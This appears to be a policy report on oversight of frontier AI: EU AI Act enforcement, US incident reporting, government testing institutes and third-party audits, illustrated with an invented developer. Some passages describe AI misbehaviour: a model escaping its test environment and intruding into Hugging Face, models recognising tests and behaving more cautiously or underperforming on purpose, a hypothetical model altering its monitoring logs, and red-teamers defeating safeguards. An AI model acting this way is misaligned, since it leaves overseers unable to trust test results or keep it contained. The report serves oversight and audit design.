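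In July the Office could not compel OpenAI to answer questions or provide access to the models. From August it could have done both, and could also have asked the Commission to block a model if the situation was urgent. The AI Act may not cover the incident, however, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official answered that the Office won't police testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

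The Commission has a reasonable argument, because Article 55 of the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. But this duty applies to companies that put such models on the EU market, so OpenAI could reply that an unreleased model is not yet covered. It could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for something that happened in July, before the power to impose fines took effect. A failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment, would be easier to punish.

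The outcome matters beyond these two companies. If the courts accept the narrow reading, the Office will be able to examine a chatbot that millions of people already use but may have no authority over a more capable model still inside the company. Legislators could settle the question faster than the courts by stating that the exemption ends when a model gets out of its test environment.

They could also clarify which incidents companies have to report. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It is already doubtful whether another incident, known as RubyGems, had to be reported. OpenAI filed no formal report about it, although the Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law does not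 make clear how serious an incident must be before companies have to report it.

A better definition would depend on both what the model did and how much damage followed. If a model escapes a test environment without harming anyone, the developer's containment has still failed. Under a definition based only on damage, the company could avoid telling the regulator about that failure until an escape did serious harm.

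### Scientific advisers and national authorities

The AI Office can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve renewable terms of 24 months. Most are academics. Members include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher and the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The panel advises on how to classify and test models, and the Commission can appoint its members directly to carry out an evaluation.

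The panel can also start a case by alerting the Office that a model may pose a systemic risk, if a simple majority of its members supports the alert. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the Office can then request information, evaluate the model or demand changes, and that the Commission may move the model to the stricter tier. The panel can also ask for information about a model if a third of its members agree, or 20 people in a panel of 60.

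These powers let scientists raise a danger that officials have missed or would prefer to ignore. But the members have other jobs and depend largely on what companies disclose. In October, they discussed the summer's incidents with Virkkunen and warned that leading developers' safety practices were inadequate and that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews.

National authorities have developed more slowly than the AI Office. Each of the 27 member states was supposed to name a single point of contact for market supervision by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高. Some of the others may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, so the figure is a rough measure of readiness.

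The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, which gives the slower countries time to catch up. But the bans and most disclosure duties already apply, so an employee whose company uses illegal emotion recognition needs an authority to complain to now. Even after naming an authority, small countries may struggle to hire specialists. They can ask the scientific panel for help under the rules that set it up, and according to EUR-Lex, the AI Office must handle these requests promptly.

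### Incident reports to American states

American state laws on frontier models rely on reports from developers. In California, a frontier developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will require a report within 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has happened. Illinois will also require incident reports.

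New York's shorter deadline gives officials a better chance to warn others before the same thing happens elsewhere. But a company may not understand an incident after three days, so its first report could be incomplete or wrong. The EU's code of practice addresses this with a short initial report followed by updates. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

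The deadline applies only to events the law counts as incidents, and California's law did not count the Hugging Face intrusion as one. Members of the public can also report incidents directly to the office. This could help after an attack on another company, since the victim has less reason than the developer to keep quiet.

The offices have different experience. California's office coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, so it knows how to act quickly in an emergency, but SB 53 does not require it to hire AI specialists. New York's new AI office is in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already receives their reports of cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The New York office is therefore better prepared to question a company about its internal controls, though it too will need people who understand the models.

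In Illinois, outside auditors will start examining large developers in 2028 and may find incidents that a company failed to report. Officials in California and New York will have little to compare companies' reports with. Starting in 2027, California's office will publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will combine the cases and remove names, which protects companies that report honestly but will make it hard for outsiders to see whether a particular company keeps having the same problem.

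### Testing bodies that can't punish

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a government taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is part of a government department and has no statutory powers. Its US counterpart also began around November 2023, within the standards agency NIST, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

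Both bodies depend on agreements with developers. Leading companies said at a summit in November 2023 that they would let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that several had not yet given the UK institute this access. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly published results from pre-release tests of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

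The institutes have since found problems that the companies had missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate its user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

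The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combined results from tests of more than 30 models. Its testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, but this was becoming harder. Defeating the protections against biological misuse took minutes of expert time on one model and hours, about forty times as long, on another released six months later. No single company could have published this comparison, because none can test its rivals' unreleased models. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests, so universities and other governments can use the same methods.

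CAISI has also examined models without permission. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, which makes its models' weights public. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. Anyone can test an open-weight model this way, so voluntary agreements matter mainly for closed or unreleased models.

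### What voluntary access gains and loses

The main advantage of voluntary access is speed. The institutes were testing unreleased models in 2024, almost two years before the AI Office could require access. A company that expects help is also likely to be more open than one that expects a fine. OpenAI's engineers could discuss the flaws in ChatGPT Agent with CAISI without worrying that the conversation would become evidence against them.

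An institute that relies on a developer for access to models mainly loses control over what it tests. The developer decides which version of a model to provide, how early and with what access, and a tester with a few days and a standard user account will find less than one with several weeks and the company's internal records. The developer can also end the arrangement, so an institute that fears losing access to the next model has a reason to soften its language about an embarrassing result or share the result only with the company.

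Companies don't have to act on what the institutes find, either. OpenAI fixed its agent quickly because the flaws threatened its own customers and were easy to fix. It's much less certain that a company would delay a major release for months because a government tester disliked the results. The companies least willing to cooperate may also most need testing, and a voluntary system doesn't reach them if their models are closed.

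These agreements mostly concern models approaching release. The Hugging Face incident shows that a model can also do harm while its developer is still testing it, so tests just before release can come too late. A voluntary body could ask for earlier access, but a company has little reason to let outsiders watch its research, which is one of its most valuable secrets.

A government can have both a testing institute and a regulator that can compel access when a company refuses. Air accident investigators look for causes and leave punishment to others, partly so that pilots and airlines will talk to them, and a testing institute could work the same way. The institute and the regulator would need clear rules about what they share. If the institute passes on everything it learns, companies will treat the two as the same body, but if it passes on nothing, the regulator may miss a danger the government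 already knows about.

### The plan to put CAISI in statute

The US government moved towards closer oversight in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful models. The order mainly concerns national security. Zweifel-Keegan calls it a "pivot", since the White House had favoured sector agencies and industry standards less than three months earlier. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but only Congress can create a permanent regulator with new powers over private companies. A later president can also revoke the order.

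The same week, a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives released a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the bill would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. Congress had allowed up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. CAISI could also charge fees to large frontier developers and pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. The draft would solve CAISI's funding problem, but CAISI would not be independent, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director.

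Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, much as in California. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports too. Fines could reach $1 million a day, compared with totals of $1 million to $3 million under the state laws. A 60-day violation could cost Larkfield $60 million, the same as its maximum EU fine.

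In return, the draft would override for three years state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. California, New York and Illinois would probably lose most of their frontier rules, although states could still regulate how people use AI. Companies would have one set of reporting duties instead of several. CAISI's staffing would also become far more important, because no state office could fill the gap if CAISI were slow to hire.

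A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new session starts in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Even with its new budget, CAISI could not veto a model's release under the House draft. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court for an order against a developer that broke the law, but CAISI's guidelines and standards would remain voluntary. The draft would leave most of the detailed examination to private auditors. CAISI would license the auditors and receive their reports.

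## How a third-party AI audit works

Private auditors already examine some frontier models, usually by agreement with the developer. Their work depends on the question they have to answer. A hospital wants to know how often a triage tool misjudges patients, while a government may want to know whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon. An audit that answers one question may not help answer the other.

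### Outputs, capabilities and company practices

The simplest audits examine only a system's outputs. Suppose an auditor gives a CV-screening tool the records of 1,000 qualified women and 1,000 qualified men, and the tool wrongly rejects 30% of the women and 20% of the men. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four percentage points, so the tool very probably treats the two groups differently. With only 50 people in each group, chance could easily produce a 10-point gap. The auditor also needs a reliable way to decide who is qualified.

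Error rates don't show how people use the tool, such as whether recruiters ever overrule it. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Other audits test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. These tests establish a minimum for what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. It will probably do about as well on similar questions, but it may do much better in real use, where people can try approaches the testers didn't think of. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless. Auditors can get closer to the worst case by testing a version without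 safeguards.

What a model can do also differs from what it tends to do. A model may be able to write malicious software but refuse nearly every request for it. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses the term "safety eval" for a test of what a model tends to do, and cautions that a safety claim can be no more reliable than the test it is based on.

An audit of a company's practices relies more on records and interviews. The auditor asks who can stop a release, whether staff ran the tests that the company's framework promises, and how the company protects its models from theft. This kind of audit could have helped settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor could have read OpenAI's tests for long-range autonomy and asked when the company decided what its framework meant.

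### From scope to follow-up

An audit starts with its scope, the list of risks, systems and parts of the company that the auditor will examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they work, because a narrow scope lets a company keep a commitment in form but not in substance. The final report should list anything the auditor left out and explain why, including any refusal of access.

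The auditor then needs criteria for what counts as good enough. These can come from laws, technical standards, common industry practice or the company's own promises. It helps to write down the tests and the pass mark before seeing any results, so that nobody can lower the pass mark afterwards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes trying to verify or disprove a developer's stated safety claims. This makes the conclusion easy to understand, but it leaves little to test when a company makes few claims, so auditors should use outside criteria as well.

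Auditors can have three main degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the replies. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal calculations, and gray-box access is somewhere in between. Auditors may also see documents and interview staff. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none.

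During this stage, the company may require auditors to work on its premises or on company laptops so that they cannot leak the model. The auditor needs to keep the test questions from the company, because they would become useless if the company trained its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting recognisable text among the questions so that auditors can later check whether a model was trained on them.

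An auditor's evidence can range from a written assurance to the results of the auditor's own tests. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, it read an unredacted draft of the company's internal review and sample data from the company's tests. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. A checklist is weaker evidence than a test, but it commits the company to specific answers.

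When judging the evidence, the auditor should give the company a chance to correct factual errors and explain odd results. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record these responses so that readers can see which objections the company raised. They also want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a company refuses access without a good reason.

The auditor's report should give the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning, any recommendations and how confident the auditor is. Under one proposal, the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full version. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

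A follow-up review shows whether the audit changed anything. When METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explained the differences, and METR promised another update if the final changes affected its opinion. Publishing both versions is good practice because readers can see which criticisms the company answered, while the updated review alone might have made it look as if the company had been right from the start.

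### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an audit with a high AAL could in principle find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

An **AAL-1** audit examines one system. The auditor has black-box access to several versions of it, can switch safety filters on and off, and can read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The company also supplies some internal documents and written assurances, which the auditor mostly accepts without checking. For example, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The audit can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not a model the company hasn't disclosed.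 Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 sabotage review among the first AAL-1 audits.

**AAL-2** covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditor has gray-box access, samples of training logs, and the company's full safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The auditor interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. An audit at this level can support the conclusion that the company reported its results accurately and followed its own release procedure. It can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody is deliberately hiding anything.

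At **AAL-3**, auditors have white-box access to every model and may examine any part of the company over several years. They follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and track the company's computing power closely enough that they could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

**AAL-4** assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make surprise inspections, examine chips for tampering, and use records that nobody can secretly alter. The conclusions should hold even against a determined, well-funded attempt at evasion, though not against a method nobody has thought of. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

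| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

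The costs are rough guesses, and the dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

AAL-2 now looks feasible where a developer cooperates. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This is at least the kind of access AAL-2 requires, but the level also depends on what the auditors do with it over the following months. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for large developers. A $1 million audit would cost Larkfield AI, the invented developer in earlier examples, 0.05% of its annual revenue. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need better tools, especially for proving that a company has accounted for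 all its computing power.

### Why auditors should examine the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly but still misjudge the company that made it. Suppose an auditor finds that Larkfield's public chatbot, based on its Heron model, is well protected. Larkfield may also use a less restricted version of Heron internally. The chatbot may become less safe next week if Larkfield connects it to new software or loosens a filter. A user may split a dangerous task into several harmless-looking conversations that would each pass a test. And a thief who copies Heron's weights from a poorly guarded server can run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

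Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for mistakes in which an auditor treats one part of a company as if it represented the whole. To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, supports this view.

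A whole-company audit requires many kinds of expertise. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and can't audit a role for which it has none. A superficial audit of everything could be worse than a thorough audit of one model if the public takes it to mean that the company has no problems. Smaller audits are still useful if the auditor states clearly what they cover.

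Audits also have to be repeated, at intervals that depend on how quickly each part of a company changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and security culture once or twice a year, conducting a separate review after a new model or a serious incident, and using software to continuously monitor settings that can change from day to day. Each conclusion would apply only under stated conditions, such as a particular model version and filter setting, and would lapse if those conditions changed.

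Nobody has yet agreed how much a system must change before an audit's conclusion lapses. If every small update counted, Larkfield's certificate would be suspended most of the time and customers would learn to ignore it. But a rule that counted only new models would let Larkfield weaken a filter and keep its certificate.

### An example: do Heron's safeguards work?

Larkfield claims that Heron's safeguards block requests for help with making biological weapons. An auditor must first make this claim testable. Larkfield and the auditor agree on a list of dangerous topics and count a request as blocked if the reply contains nothing that would help an attacker. They also agree that the claim covers every version of Heron that customers use.

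With public access alone, the auditor opens an ordinary account and sends 300 dangerous requests, all of which Heron refuses. This shows that the public chatbot refused these requests on these dates, but not whether other customers have the same safeguards or whether Larkfield noticed the account and treated it differently. Public access is better for disproving the claim, since a single useful answer would show that the safeguards don't block everything.

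The auditor learns from internal documents and interviews that Larkfield trained Heron to refuse these requests and added a separate filter that checks every conversation. The company's own report describes 20,000 tests without a failure, but customer records show that three businesses have a version without the filter. An engineer then mentions that the team loosened the filter in April, after biologists complained that it blocked ordinary questions, and nobody repeated the tests.

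The auditor can now conclude that the claim is false for three customers and that Larkfield's evidence for everyone else is out of date. The documents can't show whether the current filter works, so the auditor has to test it.

Inside the company, the auditor can test each safeguard separately. With the filter off, Heron gives useful answers to 2% of dangerous requests. The filter alone misses 1% of dangerous requests. If the two safeguards failed independently, both would fail on 0.02% of these requests, or one in 5,000. But they might fail on the same requests, such as those in an obscure language, and the combined failure rate could then be as high as 1%. The auditor therefore sends 3,000 new requests to the complete system, which blocks them all.

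### What zero failures can prove

A clean result does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small values of *p*, the solution is close to:

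p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 divided by the number of trials. The table applies this rule to a year in which Heron's users send 50,000 dangerous requests.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Useful answers per 50,000 dangerous requests |
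|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

The auditor found no failures in 3,000 trials, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.1%. At that rate, the system could still give up to about 50 useful answers a year. One failure would have raised the limit to about 0.16%.

The calculation assumes that the requests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the 3,000 requests might provide little more information than 30. The requests must also resemble those that real users send, and the grader must recognise dangerous answers. If the grader spots only 80% of failures, the upper limit rises from 0.1% to 0.125%.

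The larger problem is that the 3/n rule does not account for attackers, who do not send random requests. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A real attacker also learns from each refusal and changes the next request. Once a method works, the attacker can reuse and share it, so the failure rate for that method might be close to 100%.

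The auditor therefore also asks four experts to try to defeat the safeguards. After 60 hours, they find a method that works, and Larkfield blocks it. The auditor can report how long the experts took to find the method, much as the UK AI Security Institute does, but blocking one method does not show that the next will be harder to find.

A fair conclusion would be that Heron's filtered version probably fails on fewer than 0.1% of requests like those in the test, that skilled attackers can defeat the filter with enough effort, and that three customers do not have the filter. This is less reassuring than Larkfield's original claim but much more useful to a regulator.

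### Missing standards

Embedded evaluators work inside a company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what they should see or how they should report their findings. The Frontier Model Forum says that results are hard to compare because assessors design their studies differently. It also says that few organisations can carry out assessments rigorously and securely.

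If two auditors are competent but one gives its experts 60 hours to attack Heron and the other gives them six, a company that can choose between them has a reason to pick the second. Common rules on minimum effort would help, but Brundage and colleagues warn that companies could then optimise for the test instead of for safety. Standards that fix the goal of a test but let auditors change the questions would reduce this risk.

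Existing laws give auditors little to measure against because they mostly let frontier developers set their own standards. If a company's standards are so vague that they rule out almost nothing, an auditor may have to report that the company met them.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit is also less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the US think tank IAPS, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use test results to help decide on safeguards and release.

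Krywko describes an experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, that gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer models don't, which makes the problem harder to spot.

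For Heron, the 3,000 clean trials would be less informative if the model refuses more often when it suspects a test, because the 0.1% limit would then apply only to tests. The error would be just as worrying in a capability test, because a model that deliberately did badly would seem less dangerous than it is.

Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when nothing signals that it is being watched. For example, an auditor could examine real conversations, with users' names removed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help auditors anticipate new problems. He is right that a sample of past conversations is unlikely to contain a rare attack nobody has tried yet. But samples could show whether the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the tests, so auditors need both samples and tests.

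### What auditors may publish

Auditors see confidential material on the condition that they don't reveal it, so readers can't always check the auditors' reasoning. In its 2025 review, for example, METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

Outside review can limit the damage done by redactions. In a March 2026 review of a later sabotage risk report, METR (2026) listed five redactions and the reason for each. Four were labelled as protecting intellectual property, though METR noted that one of these was only commercially sensitive. METR judged, with a qualification about one passage, that publishing the five would have harmed Anthropic without much improving public understanding of the risk. This is more reassuring than a company's own explanation, because someone outside the company has read the missing text.

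*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company could withhold proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

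Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that decisions about redaction will be political and commercial, not technical. The distinction Amodei draws could be hard to apply. If METR found a serious weakness in Anthropic's security, for example, the finding would be both unfavourable and security-sensitive. An independent arbitrator could decide such cases, as Brundage and colleagues propose for disputes over redaction. The auditor should at least be free to say when a redaction affects the conclusion.

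### Can an embedded auditor stay independent?

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. According to Just Security, the law and policy site that published her article, she thinks an effective and transparent evaluation system needs more work. Anthropic had addressed part of this concern a week earlier, saying that evaluators need expertise and independence, should not own shares in the company they assess, and can use confidential evidence to reach public conclusions.

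These terms address the most obvious danger, that the company could bury a bad report, but not the effects of working side by side. Chiodo expects auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks to find it harder to criticise people who have become friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating staff would reduce the risk, although each new auditor would need time to learn how the company works. Using several organisations might work better, because one could notice problems that another had become used to.

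More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks for several evaluators at each company. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and be free to report disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. They say frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. They also want evaluators to disclose their methods, the access they had and the terms of the work. Disclosure is probably the easiest condition to enforce, since readers can see whether a report contains the information.

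The forum also has a longer standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises gaps in the standard's conflict-of-interest rules. It says the employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, used to advise it or are waiting for a job offer from it. Requiring disclosure and a waiting period would close these gaps fairly easily, though strict rules would shrink an already small pool of experts.

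His objection about future access is harder to answer. Private evaluators who depend on voluntary access face the same pressure as the government testing institutes, even if they own no shares and receive no payment. Disclosure doesn't remove this pressure, because everyone already knows about it.

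## Laws and agreements that require or license auditors

A law can make auditors less dependent on developers by giving auditors a right of access and by letting someone other than the developer decide who is qualified. No American law yet does both for frontier models. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers but won't license the auditors, while California will register auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The EU has a full system for approving assessors, but most of the sensitive uses on its high-risk list don't need an approved assessor.

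### When the EU requires an outside assessor

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, developers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance. They check their quality system and technical documentation, sign a declaration that the system complies, and add the CE mark that appears on many European products. The CV-screening tool described earlier is in this group, so employers could start using it before anyone outside the company that developed it has examined it. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more of these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

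Biometric systems are the exception. A developer that fully applies the EU's technical standards can either assess itself or use a notified body, an organisation approved by a member state to assess products. If the standards don't exist yet, or the developer follows only part of them, it must use a notified body. The standards are delayed, so until they are published, a company that sells facial recognition to stadiums would need an outside assessor. After that, it could assess itself if it applied them in full. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisor takes the place of the notified body.

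AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. The hospital triage tool would probably need a notified body, because EU medical device rules require one for most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. That body would check the tool against the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside body if they follow all the relevant standards, but manufacturers of high-risk AI must also follow the AI standards to do so.

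A notified body that assesses a biometric system examines the developer's quality system and technical file. It can see the training and testing data, ask for more tests or run its own. It can access the model, including its parameters, only when every other reasonable method has failed to establish whether the system complies. If the training data does not meet the Act's requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, during which the notified body periodically audits the quality system. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

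The most capable general-purpose models currently have a weaker outside check before release than a stadium's facial recognition system. The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models directly, and notified bodies do not assess the models. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories commit to having independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, but there are exceptions, for example when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

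### How a notified body gets its approval

An organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the notifying authority in its country. It describes the kinds of AI system it wants to assess and usually includes a certificate of competence from the national accreditation body. The authority checks that the organisation has enough expert staff, keeps clients' information confidential, and is independent of the developers it assesses and of their competitors. A notified body may not sell consultancy that would compromise this independence. It must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

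If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited, or two months if it relied on other evidence. The Commission then gives the body a number and adds it to a public list. The country that approved a notified body can later restrict or withdraw the approval, and the Commission can do so if the country fails to act on a body that no longer meets the requirements.

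The developer chooses and pays its notified body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. To limit this, the rules require a developer to declare that it has not made the same application to another body, and notified bodies must tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw an approval. A developer refused by a strict body can still apply to another, but the second body should know about the refusal.

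### Illinois: a yearly audit of the largest developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Large frontier developers, the companies above the compute and revenue thresholds described earlier, must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

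The audit required by the Illinois act covers only compliance with Section 10, according to the text published by the Illinois General Assembly. That section contains the duties to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, issue transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal risks, and avoid misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in Section 15, and whistleblower protection is in Section 20. The framework has to describe a procedure for handling incidents, so an auditor could check whether a company followed it, but the act doesn't require the auditor to check whether the company reported incidents to the state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations.

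The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have real responsibility for them
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages such conflicts
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
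- the lead auditor's signature

Illinois requires auditors to check whether a company keeps the promises in its framework, but not whether those promises are good enough. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer, promises to test before every release whether its Heron model can alter the logs used to monitor it. In 2028 the auditor discovers that Larkfield skipped the test for two updates. The auditor's report would have to describe the skipped tests, give Larkfield's explanation and recommend a remedy. If Larkfield had never promised the test, the auditor would have no deviation to report, although the danger would be the same.

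### Independence and access in Illinois

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including by employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The act does not license auditors or name an official to decide whether they meet these conditions, so in practice the developer makes the first judgement. It also sets no waiting period for staff who move between developer and auditor. Because it does not define "financial interest", it is unclear whether an auditor that earned most of its income from consulting for Larkfield would have one.

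Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI auditors have hardly begun to write them, so this requirement will mean little at first.

The access rule is stronger. A developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for documents about model security, though an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to defend a finding that the company disputes. The act doesn't mention interviews or direct access to a model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but the act would be clearer if it listed them.

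### Who gets to read the Illinois report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, under the same rules as for its other documents.

State officials can ask for the report, but the act gives them access "with redactions". DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. This is the act's most serious weakness, because only the attorney general can enforce the law, yet the company under suspicion decides which parts of the main evidence the attorney general may read.

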